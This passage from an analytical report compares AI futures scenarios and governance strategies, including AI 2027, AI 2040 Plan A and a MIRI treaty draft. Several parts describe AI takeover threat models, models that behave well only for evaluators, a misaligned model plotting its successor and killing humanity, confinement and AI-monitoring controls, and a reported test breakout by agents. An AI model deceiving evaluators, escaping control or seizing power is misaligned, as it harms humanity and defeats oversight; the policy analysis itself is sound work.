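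Descendent watches everyone and crushes resistance easily. A few of the systems that designed it had cared about people, so it spares a network of safe zones, together the size of North America. People there are healthy and comfortable, and free as long as they never try to leave. But they have nothing to strive for. Many retreat into virtual worlds, and few have children. By 2196 the human population has fallen to 220 million, less than 3% of today's, while Descendent has spread to hundreds of star systems.

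This is both an AI takeover and an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense. It combines the captivity of Tegmark's zookeeper scenario with the aimlessness that Ziesche and Yampolskiy fear. If none of the systems had cared about people, the story would probably have ended in extinction, so partial success at alignment may lead to dystopia.

This ending and "The cognitive revolution" follow the same events until 2030, and it is hard to find a decision that separates them. They differ in the AI systems' goals, which nobody can observe. The last clear chance to avoid this ending comes in late 2027, when a small team at FrontierAI suspects that its models behave well only because they have learned what evaluators like to see. In both endings, executives dismiss the worry and the government ignores a rival company's plea to slow down, but the people in "The cognitive revolution" are lucky.

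Even the world that the Centre for Future Generations presents as the better ending is open to doubt. People there are far richer and healthier, but entertainment draws them away from politics, something like a world government emerges with AI as its coordinator, and AI systems sometimes put their own interest in mathematics ahead of human needs. Sparrow would call this world a dystopia, and it closely resembles a comfortable form of gradual disempowerment. The best reason for hope is that humanity slows down in 2032 to decide what future it wants, but AI systems run that discussion too, and the story stops before anyone tries to overrule them.

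### Trying a policy against every world

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* makes three recommendations for every scenario. Governments should employ many more technical experts, combine scenarios with specific numerical projections, and redesign their procedures so they can change rules quickly. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. The centre also wants governments to strengthen cyber defences, labour markets and other systems that AI could disrupt.

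This advice suits all five scenarios partly because it is so general. More experts would help only if somebody listened to them. In Take-off, the American government is in regular contact with the leading developer and hears the warnings, but it wants to stay ahead of China.

CFG also concludes that a future without major disruption is unlikely. The scenarios can't support that conclusion, because the team chose which futures to include and gave no probabilities. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the effects of AI already in use. CFG mentions the language-learning company Duolingo, which requires teams to show that AI cannot do a job before they hire a person.

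A scenario set is more useful for stress-testing a policy, which means trying it against every scenario instead of only the most likely one. Suppose the EU considers a law that would let developers publish the weights of any model, however powerful. Supporters say this would prevent monopolies, while critics say it would arm criminals, and nobody can take a model back once it is on the internet.

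| World | What the law might do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | Keep AI cheap and let small communities adapt it | Good |
| Decentralised mayhem | Give hackers a strong model without safeguards | Bad |
| The agent economy | Give users an alternative to American platforms | Good |
| Silicon blackmail | Reduce Europe's dependence, if developers can still get chips | Good but fragile |
| Diplomacy, both endings | Undermine the American and Chinese limits on release | Bad |
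| Arms race, both endings | Share military advances with rivals, so governments would probably block it | Little effect |
| Take-off, both endings | Weaken any monopoly, but help terrorists | Very risky |

In Take-off, a terrorist group uses an open model without safeguards to help it engineer a virus, which it releases at an airport. Intelligence agencies have noticed the signs, and a strict lockdown stops the outbreak after a few deaths.

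Since the law works well in some scenarios and badly in others, the next step is to change it and test it again. For example, the EU could allow a model to be released openly only a year after it first goes on sale. In "Decentralised mayhem", this would give companies more time to repair their systems, although many of them ignore warnings anyway. In "The agent economy", slightly inferior open models are still useful, so the delay does little harm. In "Take-off", the delay doesn't help enough, because a model that can guide someone through making a virus can still do so a year later. Testing what each model can do would be safer than a fixed delay. The most dangerous open models there also come from American and Chinese companies, so a purely European rule wouldn't cover them.

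The result depends on which scenarios are included. CFG deliberately left out scenarios with powerful open models and little misuse, which biases this test against openness. A careful official would add one and assess how much harm a ban would do in it.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes working in the other direction, starting with a policy and trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail at this step. For the European delay rule, the writer would have to explain why companies in California and China obey it.

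### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science also designed its five scenarios for stress-testing, but mixed good and bad more evenly in each. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution of AI, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

Open Frontier scores 5 for distribution and only 2 for security. Cheap open models make middle-sized countries less dependent on the United States, but most regions outside America and Europe come to depend on Chinese systems. Openness can therefore replace one dependence with another. CFG's scenarios show this less clearly.

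In Transformation Economy, AI is generally safe and healthcare improves greatly. But two American companies hold nearly the whole market, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and people overrule AI less and less. The scenario shares some features with Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia. The Office does not call this or any of the other scenarios a dystopia.

A story's end date also affects whether a dystopia appears. The British narratives end in 2030, with only a short outlook to 2040. If CFG had stopped Take-off in 2030, its two endings would have looked the same.

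The later British set also shows how quickly scenarios become outdated. In CFG's Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. In the Office's slowest scenario, published in June 2026, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. The Office notes that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours around half the time. Progress may still plateau, but probably at a higher level than CFG imagined.

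### Political visions and vivid stories

Scenario writers make a partly political choice when they decide who causes the trouble in a story and who could have prevented it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three camps imagine AI, using one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen expects free markets and technology to create abundance, and sees regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms to marginalised groups, wants affected communities to help decide what researchers build and to be able to refuse it.

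Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each of the three texts treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They worry that policymakers who accept such a story will overlook other options. Their criticism seems a little unfair, since a warning that disaster will follow unless people act assumes that they can act. The three texts are also manifestos, written to persuade. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they did not study how such ideas reach policymakers.

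Because the set has ten endings, it is harder to accuse of treating the future as fixed, but it still has a point of view. In CFG's stories, Europe mostly suffers from decisions made in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms, while ordinary people protest or withdraw. An American executive might instead tell "Silicon blackmail" as a story about regulators who drove useful services away. CFG's "closing window" also resembles the decisive moment that each of the three camps insists on.

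Vivid details make a story easier to picture and so more believable, but every added detail makes it less likely. Suppose "Loss of control" requires five developments, each with a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 17%, and it falls further with every specific detail about drones or safe zones. People who judge such a story more likely than the broader claim that AI systems take over somehow are committing what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because the broader claim is always at least as likely as any one version of it.

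Scenario builders don't claim that their stories will come true, and they offer contrasting endings so that no single one dominates. CFG admits that judgements of plausibility vary with a person's perspective, so the team challenged its own assumptions in structured discussions and relied on outside experts to find blind spots. These precautions help, but a busy minister may still remember details such as the drones and forget that the stories weren't presented as predictions.

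Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to judge AI by its observable consequences and adjust the rules as they learn. That is sensible for harms that build up in public view, such as job losses or biased decisions. But in "Loss of control", these consequences look excellent to most people until the day of the attack.

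## AI 2027 and AI 2040: takeover, rule by a few, and a plan to avoid both

*AI 2027* also contains an AI that seems useful and obedient until it no longer needs people. The story came out in April 2025 and has two endings: AI kills everyone, or a small committee of humans keeps control of it. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for avoiding both endings.

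### One path and two endings

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI mainly to speed up AI research, because each better model helps it build the next one sooner. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI assistants. The company's safety researchers can't tell whether Agent-1 is honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

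In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company, DeepCent, is around six months behind OpenBrain, the leading American company. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to bring the country's best researchers into a single project. In early 2027 it steals one of OpenBrain's models, which narrows the American lead and gives the Americans more reason to hurry.

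By autumn 2027 a later model, Agent-4, does most of OpenBrain's research, too fast for the staff to follow. The staff find signs that it is misaligned and intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The evidence is not conclusive, and slowing down might let China take the lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into different versions depending on what they choose.

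In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 gets its successor, which people trust with more and more of the economy. The successor directs a huge expansion of robot factories, and once there are enough robots, it kills all humans with a biological weapon and sends self-copying probes into space. According to TBPN Digest (2025), the speed of the factory expansion is modelled on the Second World War, when the United States went from building no bombers to building one every hour in three years.

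In the slowdown ending, the government pools the country's computing power under OpenBrain and lets outside researchers join the safety work. OpenBrain goes back to a type of model that reasons in words people can read, so the researchers can catch misalignment as it appears. They build a superintelligence aligned with the committee.

The endings differ because of a choice that a few people make on ambiguous evidence, unlike in CFG's Take-off. That makes the story more useful to anyone who might sit on such a committee, but the right choice works only if alignment can be solved within months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, doubts that it can, which implies that the slowdown ending needs a lot of luck. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he guessed that the work would take more than a year and was unsure that even a decade would be enough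 for human researchers alone.

### Is the slowdown ending a dystopia?

The foreword to *AI 2027* calls the second branch, the slowdown, "a more hopeful way things could end". The introduction to the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan sums up the two endings as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". These descriptions are compatible, since almost anything is more hopeful than extinction, but the later one shows that the group does not regard the slowdown as a success.

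Its reason is that the committee could then take over the world. Even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI systems would offer this group various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to a takeover. The group could take over without having planned a coup, simply by accepting one of those options.

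Most people in the slowdown ending are alive and well off, so the world is not terrible in Ord's sense. Sparrow would still call it a dystopia, because everyone depends on the committee's goodwill. Whether the committee gives up its power during those months probably matters more than either judgment. If its members handed power to institutions that the public could control, historians might remember a frightening but successful year. AIs loyal to them could make their rule very hard to end if they kept it. The people who build AI may be counting on the committee to give up power. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and carry on because each sees himself as a lesser evil than his rivals.

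### The deal with China

Plan A begins in much the same race, but the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write the new scenario, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop racing. China might accept because it has the same fears about AI and is also losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try as hard as they can to cheat. It has three parts:

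- **New chips:** the two governments jointly control the supply. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and all are in the two countries or in places that depend on them.
- **Existing chips:** inspectors find them through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. The authors estimate that they could locate 98.5%.
- **Data centres:** all these chips go to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

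Most other countries also join. They agree to the rules, over which they have little say, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan, adds that people can keep using existing models while the two governments pause the development of new ones.

After the pause, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of soon after 2030.

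Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons against a longer delay. Treaties break down. Someone could slowly build a dangerous military AI on chips that inspectors missed, although the authors think this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, and once an ordinary university computer could train a dangerous model, governments could enforce the delay only with measures that look authoritarian. A delay that lasted too long could therefore require something like the surveillance state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario. Plan A avoids this mainly by ending the delay before that point.

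### What each measure is meant to prevent

Kokotajlo lists five large problems with building superintelligence, from least to most worrying: misuse by terrorists and other weak groups, the loss of nearly all jobs, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. The table matches the plan's main measures to these problems.

| Measure | What it does | Failure it is meant to prevent |
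|---|---|---|
| A shared limit on capabilities | Gives researchers about a decade to solve alignment | AI takeover and extinction |
| Total research transparency | Shows outsiders how companies train AI and which values they give it | Hidden misalignment and secret loyalty to a leader |
| Wide diffusion of AI | Lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up | Rule by one company or government |
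| Data centres that a rival can destroy | Removes the extra computing power if the deal fails | A faster race, or a war to stop one |
| Monitored economic zones | Keep risky production where all parties can inspect it | Misuse, and one country outgrowing the other |
| A citizen's dividend | Pays everyone a share of the income from AI | Poverty after mass job loss |

The plan relies on transparency more than the table shows. Companies would publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, while conversations with customers would stay private. Safety researchers could then learn from every company's mistakes. A government could see whether its rival was breaking the deal, and voters could find out whether a popular AI favoured its maker's politics. Companies would also gain less of a lead from secrets, so others could catch up more easily. Davidson and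 colleagues' proposals against AI-enabled coups would be much easier to carry out, because it is hard to train a secret loyalty into a model while the public is watching.

The economic zones address a less obvious danger, that unequal growth could lead to war. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. China might prefer to fight before that happened. The countries therefore use tradable permits for computing power to limit their growth to one doubling a year.

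The plan also has to get honest work out of AI systems that may still be misaligned, and at first it relies on confining them. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Other teams keep trying to break the defences. If an AI did escape, people would be ready to bargain with it as well as fight it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these measures would not hold a superintelligence, so the limit has to stay in place until alignment research succeeds. If the research never succeeded, the pause could continue indefinitely.

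### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, which correspond to the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence and differ mostly in who slows down their AI development.

In Plan D, companies keep racing, and superintelligence arrives around 2031. The group expects that on this path either people will lose control of their AI systems or a few people will end up in control of everyone else, so both endings of *AI 2027* remain possible.

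In Plan C, the leading company slows down unilaterally and uses its lead to work on safety. The group expects the lead to be small and the company to be reluctant to give it up. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third, which would leave one month for a problem that Kokotajlo thinks will take more than a year. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but the people from AI companies had little reason to make their own employers look careless.

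Under Plan B, the American government slows AI development without a deal with China. It could hold back every American company at once, which avoids the main weakness of Plan C. But it could do so only while the country stayed ahead, and it would have a strong motive to sabotage Chinese projects to extend that lead. If the plan succeeded, one government would have the only superintelligence, so the plan could easily end like the slowdown branch.

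Plan S would shut down advanced AI development, possibly for decades. The main worry is that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume where it stopped. A reader suggested making a restart harder by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. The team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little in a world full of advanced AI, but those chips might be enough to overtake everyone in a world that had given AI up.

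The authors do not expect the world to follow their plan. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, they give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. Yet the team puts the chance that misaligned AI drives humanity extinct at 10–30%, as Qubit reports. Some of the gap may come from hopes of a better path than the current one, but it also allows for futures in which AI rules and people survive, an ending that *AI 2027* does not include.

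### What remains troubling in Plan A

By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work, compared with about 62% in its version of 2027. Everyone else lives mainly on the citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the steep fall in most prices. Growth alone cannot explain this 64-fold rise in two years if the economy at most doubles each year. The dividend follows the production of computing power, so it is a poor measure of whether people could afford things that machines can't make, such as land in a popular city.

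Kokotajlo describes life at this point as materially wonderful and socially hard to predict. People would live in new homes built by robots, while old political parties and ideologies might disappear within a few years. As in gradual disempowerment, the state would no longer depend on most people's work, and Plan A brings this about deliberately. Its main protection is that many competing companies offer similar AI, so none can manipulate elections or withhold its services. But spreading power among dozens of companies and governments does not necessarily give it to the public, and the companies could share an interest in a smaller dividend.

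Voters would keep their formal power, and AI is meant to help them use it well. AI advisers with a record of accurate forecasts would tell the public which policies were likely to work. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that they could convince people that the alternatives would bring mass poverty, rule by technology companies or even the end of the world. This explanation for a sudden improvement in American politics is one of the scenario's weakest parts, because the public would rely on the advisers while researchers still did not know how to make AI fully trustworthy. Such advisers could presumably also persuade the country to adopt bad policies.

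Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Human leaders still decide everyday policy, but if one of them tried to stage a coup or launch missiles for no reason, an AI would refuse. Alexander argues that by then most of the remaining danger comes from people. However, AI systems would now hold decisive power, so Plan A ends in a kind of slow, voluntary AI takeover, which Barak and Sparrow would both object to.

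The handover might also protect bad governments. Under the plan, each country could give its AI systems its own values, and the leader of China would remain in charge of daily decisions. An AI that prevented all coups would also prevent one against a dictator. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which rival powers use AI to enforce a permanent compromise. The plan leaves open whether AI should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths, and how much of this danger remained would depend on that choice.

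Individuals could also lock in their own values. One reader imagined a religious believer who asks an AI assistant to keep him faithful for the rest of his life. Others in his community might copy him to prove their devotion, until doubt became almost impossible. Nobody would have forced them, so this would be a small version of Ord's desired dystopia, and Plan A's safeguards against dictators would not prevent it.

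### Is superintelligence close enough to justify this?

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi writes that the loudest objection to the plan, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon. If so, governments would make large sacrifices to slow AI development that was already slow. The journalist Timothy B. Lee goes further and rejects the assumption that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, the slowdown committee might own a very valuable technology without being able to rule the world.

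By late 2026, events had followed the early chapters of *AI 2027* fairly closely. Coding agents had spread quickly, and hacking was the first AI skill to alarm governments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. But Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was now the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the story, and the choice between its two endings had not yet arisen.

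A correct forecast about coding agents does not show that the scenarios are right about robot factories or a world committee, but it does make their dates harder to dismiss as fantasy. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. In that case, the shared limit would do little harm because no model would come near it, but companies would still have to publish their research and submit to inspection for no good reason.

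### Whether governments would agree

Semafor's *View* calls the plan "a bit like a fairy tale" because world leaders would have to put aside politics, greed and personal interest. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that politicians would first have to believe in superintelligence and then see AI policy as inseparable from relations with China, when most of them treat these as separate subjects. The reader also thinks politicians do not choose policies by that kind of reasoning.

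Kokotajlo answers that he should still recommend what would actually work, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He also expects the audience to change. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that he predicts an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. Governments sometimes adopt drastic plans in a crisis, but a frightened president might just as easily choose Plan B, which requires no agreement with a rival.

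He could also seize the AI companies. The same reader points out that the scenario omits this option, although American law and past nationalisations provide ways to do it and voters already dislike the companies. Drastic measures are conceivable in the United States, which once banned alcohol. The reader doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it under private control.

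Nationalisation seems a more serious problem for Plan A than ordinary political reluctance. It would not prevent a deal, since Chinese inspectors could visit a state data centre as easily as a private one, but it would make wide diffusion much less likely. Two governments might control all advanced AI, and the plan would then have replaced rule by a few executives with rule by a few officials. Kokotajlo does not want a single global regulator, so each country would supervise its own companies, but that helps only while the companies are independent of their government. Transparency would remain a safeguard as long as neither government restricted what the public could see.

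### If the deal collapses

Arms-control agreements have a mixed record. The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A failed after several years, the result could be worse than if no one had tried it, because the world would then be racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

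AI 2040 proposes making the extra computing power easy to destroy. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. The two sides could also build these centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the owner's home territory. Destroying the centres would return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal, so neither would expect to gain much by breaking it.

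This makes sense in the first year or two. By 2035, according to ITmedia, AI and robots do about 85% of all work in the scenario, and most of the computing power behind them is new. Destroying it would shut down much of the economy that feeds and houses people. A government might refuse to carry out such a threat, in which case the threat would not deter anyone. If it did carry it out, the collapse could itself be a catastrophe. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness and has held so far, but has come close to failing.

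Secret projects could undermine the deal without openly breaking it. One reader noticed that the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and asked why a hidden laboratory would need more than ten years to finish a year's work, especially when everyone else publishes their methods. The best answer is that a laboratory with 1.5% of the world's chips would have so little computing power that experiments that take a large company weeks would take it years. A new and much more efficient method could still change this. The team behind the plan tries to make such discoveries less likely by steering companies towards larger training runs instead of cleverer algorithms, and expects fewer people to look for secrets that they would have to publish. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says the team is still very uncertain about which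 strategy is best, and that its members had different intuitions about secret projects in particular.

Publication is also hard to reverse. A government can disable a data centre or tighten a limit that is too loose, but it cannot withdraw a training method that has already been published. A single paper could show anyone how to turn an ordinary open model into a dangerous one, and transparency would then have caused the kind of misuse that the rest of the plan is meant to prevent. It might be safer to publish methods in stages and let inspectors from several countries see the most dangerous ones first.

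## Choosing a strategy when avoiding one failure makes another likelier

Publishing AI training methods, as Plan A would require, makes it harder to hide a plot but easier for criminals to build a dangerous model. Most strategies for advanced AI involve a similar tradeoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies by their risk of four kinds of catastrophe. The paper gives the views of their team, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not necessarily those of the whole institute.

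### Four catastrophes and four strategies

The four catastrophes are:

- **Loss of control:** AI systems take power from humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests, which probably leads to extinction.
- **Misuse:** malicious or careless people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for example with a biological weapon.
- **War:** great powers fight a catastrophic war connected with AI.
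- **Authoritarian lock-in:** harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

Different dystopias can fall into different groups. A permanent human tyranny is a form of lock-in, while a world in which AI keeps people comfortable but captive is a form of loss of control. War and misuse are outcomes themselves, but they can also lead to other outcomes.

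The strategies are broad scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Coordinated halt:** countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They then stop the most advanced development, perhaps for decades, until there is good reason to think it is safe to continue.
- **US national project:** the American government takes charge of AI development, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI in the rest of the world.
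- **Light regulation:** private companies stay in charge, much as they are now, and the government mostly helps them with security.
- **Threats of sabotage:** the United States and China each threaten to disrupt the other's most advanced projects, through cyberattacks or even by destroying data centres, so neither dares to go too far.

The table gives the team's ratings of the risks in each scenario.

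| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Moving from light regulation to a national project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low, because terrorists would find it harder to get the best models. But it raises the risk of war, since rivals may attack before the project succeeds, and the risk of lock-in, since whoever runs a successful project could rule the world. This is roughly Barak's choice between distribution and control. Threats of sabotage reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control compared with light regulation, but make war more likely.

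The halt is rated at least as well as every other strategy in every column. Anyone who accepted the ratings could therefore choose it without deciding whether a dictatorship is worse than a war. But the ratings are the team's own judgement and use only three levels. The halt and light regulation both get "medium" for lock-in, although inspectors in every large data centre would threaten freedom very differently from a few unsupervised companies. The ratings also assume that governments have agreed on a halt and can enforce it, and Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of doing so as a separate drawback.

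### Why the team prefers a halt

Their main reason is that alignment looks hard and may take decades to solve. They expect the other strategies to leave too little time for it.

A national project would also have to stay ahead of China, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware and software limits, align its AI, turn that AI into a decisive advantage and then use the advantage well. Failure at any of these stages would defeat the project, and many of the failures would be catastrophic. Even at the last stage, officials might use the AI to seize power, or they might be so worried about abuse that they never used it.

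Barnett and Scher think light regulation probably can't last, because governments will want more control once private AI systems can help design new weapons. Its supporters hope that having many developers would spread power more evenly. Barnett and Scher respond that AI could still produce enormous inequality, and that someone could still try to seize power through methods like extortion. They call the net effect unclear, though they rate lock-in as a smaller danger under light regulation than under a national project.

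Threats of sabotage work only if each country can see what its rival is doing and stop it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. That is plausible while advanced AI needs many thousands of chips, but much less so if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous. Even if the threats worked, both countries might rush ahead for economic reasons.

The team accepts that a dictator could also abuse a halt. It wants countries to negotiate one early, with the same rules for everybody, so that the winner of a race does not impose it on the rest. But Barnett and Scher write that centralised control of computing power "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and they include how to avoid this during a long moratorium among their open research questions.

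The paper lists the assumptions readers are most likely to reject, including the difficulty of alignment and the weakness of defensive technology. Someone who thought alignment was fairly easy would lower the ratings for loss of control. The halt would then lose its biggest advantage but carry the same risk of lock-in, making the choice much less obvious.

### A draft treaty and its authoritarian risks

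Six months later the team drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some open models of 2025 already exceeded, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Companies could still own data centres and run existing models.

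The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. This would seriously restrict freedom, but it might prevent more intrusive controls later. The computing power needed for a given level of AI has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, within three years one chip could do work that had required 16, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so restricting them could spare everyone else from surveillance.

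The team concedes that its plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could abuse the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs or the tracking of researchers. The draft includes several safeguards:

- **Vetoes:** the United States and China must agree on all major decisions. The head of the technical body can change some limits alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.
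- **Confidentiality:** inspectors may pass on only information that is relevant to the agreement.
- **Whistleblowers:** member countries must protect people who report violations, and offer them asylum.
- **Limits on force:** members may attack AI facilities only as a last resort to prevent superintelligence. They may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government.
- **Reviews:** all members can attend a conference every three years to assess how the agreement is working.

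Most of these safeguards protect governments from one another and do much less to protect citizens from their own government. For example, the whistleblower rules cover people who report hidden chips or banned research, but not clearly an official who reveals that her government is using its list of researchers to persecute critics. Either leading power could veto an inspection on its own territory, and at least at first, only those two could amend the agreement.

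The treaty has no end date, and either power could block any relaxation. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but it would equally suit a government that had grown used to its new powers. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but only if it handed over or disabled its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

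That right to attack also makes the low rating for the risk of war look optimistic. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but that promise wouldn't bind countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries had nuclear weapons, attacking it to enforce the halt could start a war, which the halt was meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the current path is far worse. On that path, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

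The comparison is hard to reconcile with the team's pessimism about alignment. A few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and the team's 2025 report says that the AI produced by a national race would be aligned only "miraculously". If alignment fails nine times in ten, and half of those who succeed make themselves dictators, the race leads to human dictatorship only 5% of the time. A decades-long halt could easily carry a higher risk of dictatorship than that. Extinction would still be an excellent reason to avoid the race, but the claim about authoritarianism holds only if alignment is likelier to succeed than the team seems to expect.

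Barak's worry that inspectors could become too powerful applies here too. The team can answer that its inspectors would watch chips and a limited number of specialists, and leave most people alone, but this answer weakens with time. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Coding agents have spread quickly since then, so a halt that began now would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

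### An invented example: extinction against dictatorship

Ratings of low, medium and high are not enough to decide how much extra risk of dictatorship is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction, but a calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. The probabilities in this example are invented and do not describe any real policy.

A government can either centralise AI or distribute it. A good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a permanent dictatorship is worth d.

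| Policy | Extinction | Dictatorship | Good future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.75 + 0.20d |
| Distribute | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.80 + 0.05d |

Centralising is better if 0.75 + 0.20d is greater than 0.80 + 0.05d, which is true when d is greater than 1/3. In a hundred such worlds, centralising would lead to fifteen more dictatorships, ten fewer extinctions and five fewer good futures.

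If d is 1/3, a guaranteed dictatorship is as good as a one-in-three chance of a good future and a two-in-three chance of extinction. With the values from Greaves's dictatorship example, d is 0.02, and distributing scores higher, at 0.801 to 0.754. Someone who cared mostly about people alive today, and expected the regime to treat them tolerably, might put d at 0.5. Centralising would then score higher, at 0.85 to 0.825. Bostrom's maxipok favours distributing here whatever the value of d, because it depends only on the chance of a good future, which is 80% with distributing and 75% with centralising.

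Now suppose that people manage to end the dictatorship with probability r, and that a good future follows. If the regime's years are few compared with the time afterwards, the dictatorship is worth r + (1 − r)d instead of d. Centralising wins if this is more than 1/3, which means

r > (1/3 − d) / (1 − d)

If the dictatorship is worse than extinction, d is negative. Centralising then loses unless there is a good chance of escape.

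| Value of the dictatorship if it never ends (d) | Chance of escape needed for centralising to win |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 17% |
| 0 | More than 33% |
| −0.5 | More than 56% |
| −1 | More than 67% |

These are chances over the regime's whole life, so even a very stable regime might pass. Suppose each year it has a probability a of giving way to a good future and a probability b of ending in extinction. Then r = a / (a + b). If d is 0, centralising is the better choice whenever a is more than half of b. A regime with only a 0.1% yearly chance of reform would then pass if its yearly chance of extinction was below 0.2%. This illustrates Bostrom's point about plateaus, that what comes after the regime can matter more than how long it lasts.

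The assumption that freedom leads straight to a good future is optimistic. If the people who overthrew the regime faced the original choice again, their freedom would be worth about 0.82 instead of 1. With d at 0, the chance of escape would then have to exceed about 41%.

### What the example leaves out

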